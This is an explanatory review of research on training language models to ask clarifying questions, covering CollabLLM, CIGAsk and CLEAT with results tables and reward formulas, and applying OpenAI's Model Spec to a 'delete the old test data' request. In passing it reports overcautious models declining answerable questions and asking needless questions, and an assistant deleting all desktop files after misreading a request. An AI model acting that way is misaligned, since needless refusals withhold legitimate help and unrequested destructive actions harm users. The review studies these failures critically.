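In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that models often assume one reading of an ambiguous request because raters judge each reply on its own. They propose that several raters, each with their own reading in mind, answer the model's question and then judge its final answer. If three of five people asking about football mean soccer, an answer about soccer satisfies only those three, while a good question can lead to the right answer for all five. They break ties in favor of the direct answer so that the model doesn't learn to ask unnecessary questions.

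Tests of the idea used simulated users instead of human raters. The table compares models that always asked a question before answering. The scores, out of 100, measure how well the final answers matched the ones users wanted.

| Model | Trained on example questions only | Plus single-reply scores | Plus scores from the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
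| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Looking ahead clearly helped the models choose better questions. But every model had to ask, so this comparison can't show that single-reply ratings make a model ask less. The single-reply scores also came from a general-purpose program, while the look-ahead scores came from the task itself.

A version based on Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask was less successful. It asked about 56% of the time, and its choices matched people's labels of which questions were ambiguous in 53.7% of cases, barely more than the 52.1% expected from asking equally often at random.

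### How rarely chatbots asked

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) studied logs of real conversations with OpenAI models. The models clarified something in 2% of their turns, and users did so in 6% of theirs. The abstract says models are three times less likely than humans to start a clarification, but the humans in that comparison are the models' own users, who have a different role. In another set of conversations, where people played the assistant, they also clarified in only 2% of turns.

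The models differed more from human assistants in how much they said. The models gave users more than the users had asked for in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. A long reply can cover several interpretations of a request without a clarifying question, but the user then has to find the relevant part. Users also corrected or rephrased their requests in about 23% of turns with the models and 7% with human assistants. The two sets of conversations involved different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

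Shaikh and colleagues then tested seven models on real opening requests, using a program to predict which users would otherwise have to clarify or follow up. The models responded appropriately to 96% of the requests that needed no question, but to only 2% of the rest. When a similar program told Llama 3.1 8B which requests to ask about, its overall score rose to 54%, while the unmodified models averaged 23%. The program's predictions were far from perfect, so some of the questions the models didn't ask may have been unnecessary.

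These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones ask more often in some tests. The study also didn't compare models before and after preference training. Shaikh and colleagues note that models tend to follow instructions even without being trained to, probably because their training text contains many instructional articles. Preference training is a plausible reason the models didn't ask more questions, but it may not be the only one.

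### CollabLLM: rewarding what a reply leads to

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by scoring each reply on the conversation that might follow it.

1. The model writes several replies to the same message.
2. Another model plays the user, who has a hidden goal, and continues the conversation for up to two more turns. This happens three times for each reply.
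3. A program scores the resulting conversations and averages the scores.
4. Training makes the model more likely to produce the replies with the highest averages.

The score for a conversation is

Score = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's rating

Task success might be whether the final code passes its tests. Tokens are words or parts of words, and λ is the penalty for each one. For code and mathematics, λ was 0.0005, so the penalty for a 100-token exchange was 0.05, and it stopped growing after 2,000 tokens. The judge, another language model, rated the assistant from 0 to 1 on how engaging and interactive it was.

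In one example, the user wanted a function to split a text file into words. An ordinary model wrote one that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. CollabLLM first asked about the user's preferences. A program that rated the helpfulness of each reply in isolation gave a higher score to the code with the unrequested extras. When the score included two further turns, the question scored much higher, because the user's answers led to code that passed the tests.

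The next table compares the original model, the same model prompted to ask questions, and the version of CollabLLM with the highest interactivity ratings. All scores are out of 100.

| Test | Original | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, similarity to the target article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code, share that passed | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Mathematics, share correct | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
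| Documents, interactivity | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Code, interactivity | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Mathematics, interactivity | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

Interactivity rose much more than task success. The judge's instructions reserve the top mark for assistants that ask all the relevant questions, so the training rewarded models for asking questions as well as for the results those questions produced.

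Unusually, CollabLLM's developers also tested it on real people, paying 201 of them to write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of the three assistants. CollabLLM's users were 17.6% more satisfied than the original model's and finished 10.4% sooner. They also finished 15.6% sooner than users of the prompted model, which often asked unnecessary questions. One person complained that CollabLLM had asked for information they had already given.

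### CIGAsk: rewarding an informative answer

Li and colleagues developed a method called CIGAsk after finding that prompts alone led to constant or vague questions. A good final result doesn't show which question helped, so CIGAsk scores each question by the reply it brings. A fixed copy of the model estimates how likely the correct answer is with and without the user's reply.

Information gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

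If the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3, so the reward for the question is about 0.33. The reward is about zero if the question only gets the user to repeat the request.

This reward applies only if the model asks something, so CIGAsk also rewards the decision to ask. People labelled each training question as ambiguous or clear.

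| | Model asks | Model does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

The model also earns up to 1 point for the accuracy of its final answer.

In one test question, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward from a table that covers both 2018 and 2019. A model that had only been told it could ask questions replied, "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure, 131,028. CIGAsk asked which period the user meant. The simulated user said the end of 2019, and CIGAsk gave the correct figure, 73,260.

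The main test contained 1,952 questions about financial tables and text. All the methods below used the same model, Qwen2.5 7B. Answer scores range from 0 to 1.

| Method | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer at once | 0.31 | 0% | 0% |
| Always ask first | 0.18 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt that allows questions | 0.48 | 33% | 41% |
| Training on example conversations | 0.58 | 0% | 0% |
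| CIGAsk | 0.80 | 87% | 26% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for deciding | 0.74 | 17% | 4% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for information | 0.74 | 76% | 17% |

Without the reward for deciding, the model rarely asked. Without the reward for information, it asked nearly as often as before, but its answers after asking were less accurate. When Li and colleagues let the model score its own questions as it learned, instead of using the fixed copy, the answer score fell to 0.61 and the model asked about only 23% of the ambiguous questions.

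CIGAsk also did well when trained separately on two other question sets, one about short passages and one about general knowledge. On the general-knowledge set, 51.1% of its answers were exactly right, compared with 10.9% for the model trained only on example conversations. But the method needs a known correct answer and a label for every training question, and it is hard to define one correct answer for a request like tidying a folder.

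### CLEAT: learning what a question is worth

An informative reply may still not help. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, give the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about the user but doesn't help the agent choose. Asking when the user needs to arrive does. (These researchers are not the Huang and colleagues who tested agents on AM-Bench.)

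CLEAT therefore estimates how much a question improves the result:

Value of a question = average result after asking − average result of carrying on

An agent that carries on can still ask its own questions, so a question gets no credit for a success the agent would have had anyway. The usual value of information assumes that whoever gets the answer makes the best use of it, but here a question is worth nothing if the agent ignores the user's reply.

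To measure this, the researchers pause a simulated task and usually run five continuations from the same point, with the same hidden user goal. In two, the agent carries on. In two more, it first asks a question that a small program, the controller, rates as promising. In the fifth, it asks a different question. If carrying on fails once and succeeds once, it averages 0.5. If both continuations with the promising question succeed, they average 1, so that question is worth the difference, 0.5. The controller learns to predict these values, and the agent learns from the same results.

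The researchers repeat the measurements because the values change during training. For example, if the agent learns to look up the missing fact itself, both continuations without the question may succeed, and the question then has no value. In use, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it if that value is above zero.

CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten of its test settings. The table shows six of them, with scores as percentages. All the methods used Qwen3 4B, and the middle column gives whichever of the 12 main alternatives did best.

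| Test | Untrained model | Best alternative | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 26.7 | 50.5 | 63.7 |
| Judging whether an instruction is complete | 65.7 | 77.5 | 84.0 |
| Airline tasks using tools | 23.8 | 33.3 | 35.0 |
| Telecom tasks using tools | 20.0 | 24.2 | 24.9 |
| Questions with missing information | 38.7 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| Questions with a false premise | 57.2 | 60.2 | 61.3 |

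The gains on travel planning and on judging instructions are large. Most of the others in the table are small enough that chance differences between the three runs could explain them.

In one question, the modulus, a number needed for the calculation, had been removed. CLEAT asked for it, learned that it was 23, and solved the problem. Two other trained models assumed a number and got the wrong answer. Across all the questions with missing information, CLEAT cleared up every missing point in only 35% but answered 48% correctly, so some of its correct answers must have involved a lucky guess or a missing detail that didn't matter.

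The researchers also tried choosing training questions by how much they would reveal about the user's goal. On the airline tasks, the score fell to 23.3%, lower than the 26.7% without this guidance. Questions and actions shared a limited number of turns, so the agent may have used turns to learn about the user that it needed to make the booking.

### Why asking often isn't the same as good judgement

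If 80 of 100 instructions are incomplete, a model that always asks will make the right choice 80% of the time without telling complete instructions from incomplete ones. In one test, CLEAT asked for clarification on 85.6% of the incomplete instructions. Its 84.0% accuracy in the table also counts the complete instructions, which it should have acted on. Other methods that asked at similar rates differed a lot in accuracy.

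The balance of clear and ambiguous requests can also change which model looks better. On a set of questions about short passages, CollabLLM asked for clarification on about 53% of the ambiguous questions and answered 72% of the clear ones directly. GPT-4o asked for clarification on about 15% of the ambiguous questions and answered 96% of the clear ones directly. An average that weights the two kinds of question equally favours CollabLLM, by 63% to 56%. But Li and colleagues report that only about 22% of the questions were ambiguous. With that mix, CollabLLM would make the right choice 68% of the time and GPT-4o 78%. If needless and missing questions are equally bad, CollabLLM does better only when more than 38% of requests are ambiguous.

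By the same calculation, CIGAsk looks less selective. About 16% of the financial questions were ambiguous. Out of 1,000, the Qwen version would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about 61% of its requests would be needless. The same training gave a much better balance in another model, Gemma 2 9B, which asked for clarification on about 81% of the ambiguous questions and only 3% of the clear ones. About 17% of its requests would be needless, and its answer score of 0.77 was nearly as high.

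*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested methods for working out which thing a speaker is referring to. One method that asked questions was right 78.2% of the time, while a model that never asked was right 79.2%. Each question also lowered the score, so the method that asked did worse overall. But another method asked in every ambiguous case and in no clear one, so models can learn when to ask, at least on a narrow task. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) found that Llama 4 Scout usually worked out what users wanted but lost points for taking too many turns.

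Training can easily make a model too cautious. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained models to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, the model declined far too many of them and gave fewer correct answers.

The details of a reward can also encourage bad questions. *When and What to Ask* (2026) deducts 2 points if a model answers too early and 0.8 if it asks a question that targets none of the missing information. A question that targets some of it earns 0.8, and one that covers all of it earns 1. This scoring discourages vague questions, but it also rewards a model for combining several questions into one, the fault Pu and colleagues found most often.

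### Whether simulated users are good teachers

CollabLLM's writing study is the best evidence that a model can learn from simulated users to ask real people useful questions. But the participants were paid and had to continue for at least eight turns, whereas someone using an assistant at work can ignore a question or give up. The participants were also writing, and a question about tone can give a writer ideas. One participant said CollabLLM's questions made them think of things they never would have otherwise. A user who has asked an agent to fix a bug may have less patience for questions.

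CollabLLM instructed its simulated user to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes and put in little effort. CIGAsk's simulated user had an exact intended meaning, but could give only the detail the model asked for, in under 20 words. It answered vague questions by asking the model to be more specific. This probably teaches a model to ask precise questions, but CIGAsk's simulated user, like HiL-Bench's answering program, is less forgiving than many real people would be.

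An unreliable simulated user can make the trained assistant worse. When Li and colleagues used a small model to play the user, its replies fitted the intended meaning in only one of the eight ambiguous cases they checked. In one case, it answered "Fiscal Year 2019" when the intended meaning was the first to second quarter. The assistant trained with it scored 0.68 on its answers instead of 0.80 and asked about 46% of ambiguous questions instead of 87%. A larger model gave fitting replies in all eight cases, and training with it worked almost as well as training with GPT-4o.

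A simulated user may also give more help than a real one could. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the simulated user knew the correct answer but was not allowed to state it. Asking for clarification raised Llama 3's score on unambiguous questions from 31.2 to 42.9, although these needed none. The researchers take this as a sign that clarification can help a model find the right answer in general. The simulated user's replies may also have contained hints that a real person, who doesn't know the answer, couldn't give.

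Simulation lets CLEAT return to the same moment several times and compare results, which would be impossible with real users because they would remember the earlier attempts. But simulating long tasks takes a lot of computation. *Asking What Matters* calculates that judging one set of questions by its results could require a coding agent to take up to 30 steps. It instead rewards questions that the report doesn't already answer, that don't repeat each other, that the user can probably answer, and that are relevant to the task. This takes much less computation, but a question can meet all four conditions without leading to better code.

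None of the three main methods learned from real people how annoying a question is. CollabLLM penalizes the number of words in a conversation, CIGAsk applies a fixed penalty of 0.3 for asking for clarification when the user's question is already clear, and CLEAT applies no penalty unless the test sets one. Without a penalty, CLEAT's controller will ask a question even if it predicts that the answer will raise the chance of success by only one percentage point. LookOut, by contrast, would have waited if the user was busy.

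### Applying OpenAI's rules to "delete the old test data"

Developers also write rules for how their models should handle unclear requests. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. One rule, listed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, is "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." This rule is a guideline, a kind of default that may not suit every user or situation.

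The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) describes a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. It treats this as pursuing the wrong goal because of a misunderstanding. To avoid this, the Model Spec says the assistant should work out which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and ask questions as appropriate.

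Suppose a programmer tells an agent to "delete the old test data". "Test data" could mean the sample files that a project's automatic tests need, the results of past tests, or the contents of a test database. "Old" could mean created before a certain date or no longer in use. The agent can search for the possible files and list them without asking, because that is safe under every reading. Which files it should permanently delete depends heavily on what the programmer meant, so it should ask before deleting any. The list lets it ask a specific question, such as whether to delete only last year's results or also the sample files that no current test uses.

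If the agent can move the files somewhere the programmer can easily restore them from, it could reasonably state its assumption and go ahead. The rule helps less when the programmer is away, or when the agent is 95% sure of the meaning but has found no backup. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves the agent to weigh how likely a mistake is against how much harm it would do.

The training methods don't automatically teach a model to consider how much harm a wrong guess would do. CIGAsk deducts 0.3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous request, regardless of whether the wrong guess would lose a scratch file or the only copy of a year's results. CLEAT can take the difference into account, but only if the test's score does. Suppose the agent would delete the right files 80% of the time without asking and 95% of the time after asking. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, asking raises the average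 score by 0.15. If deleting the wrong files scores −10 instead, the average is −1.2 without asking and 0.45 after asking, an increase of 1.65.
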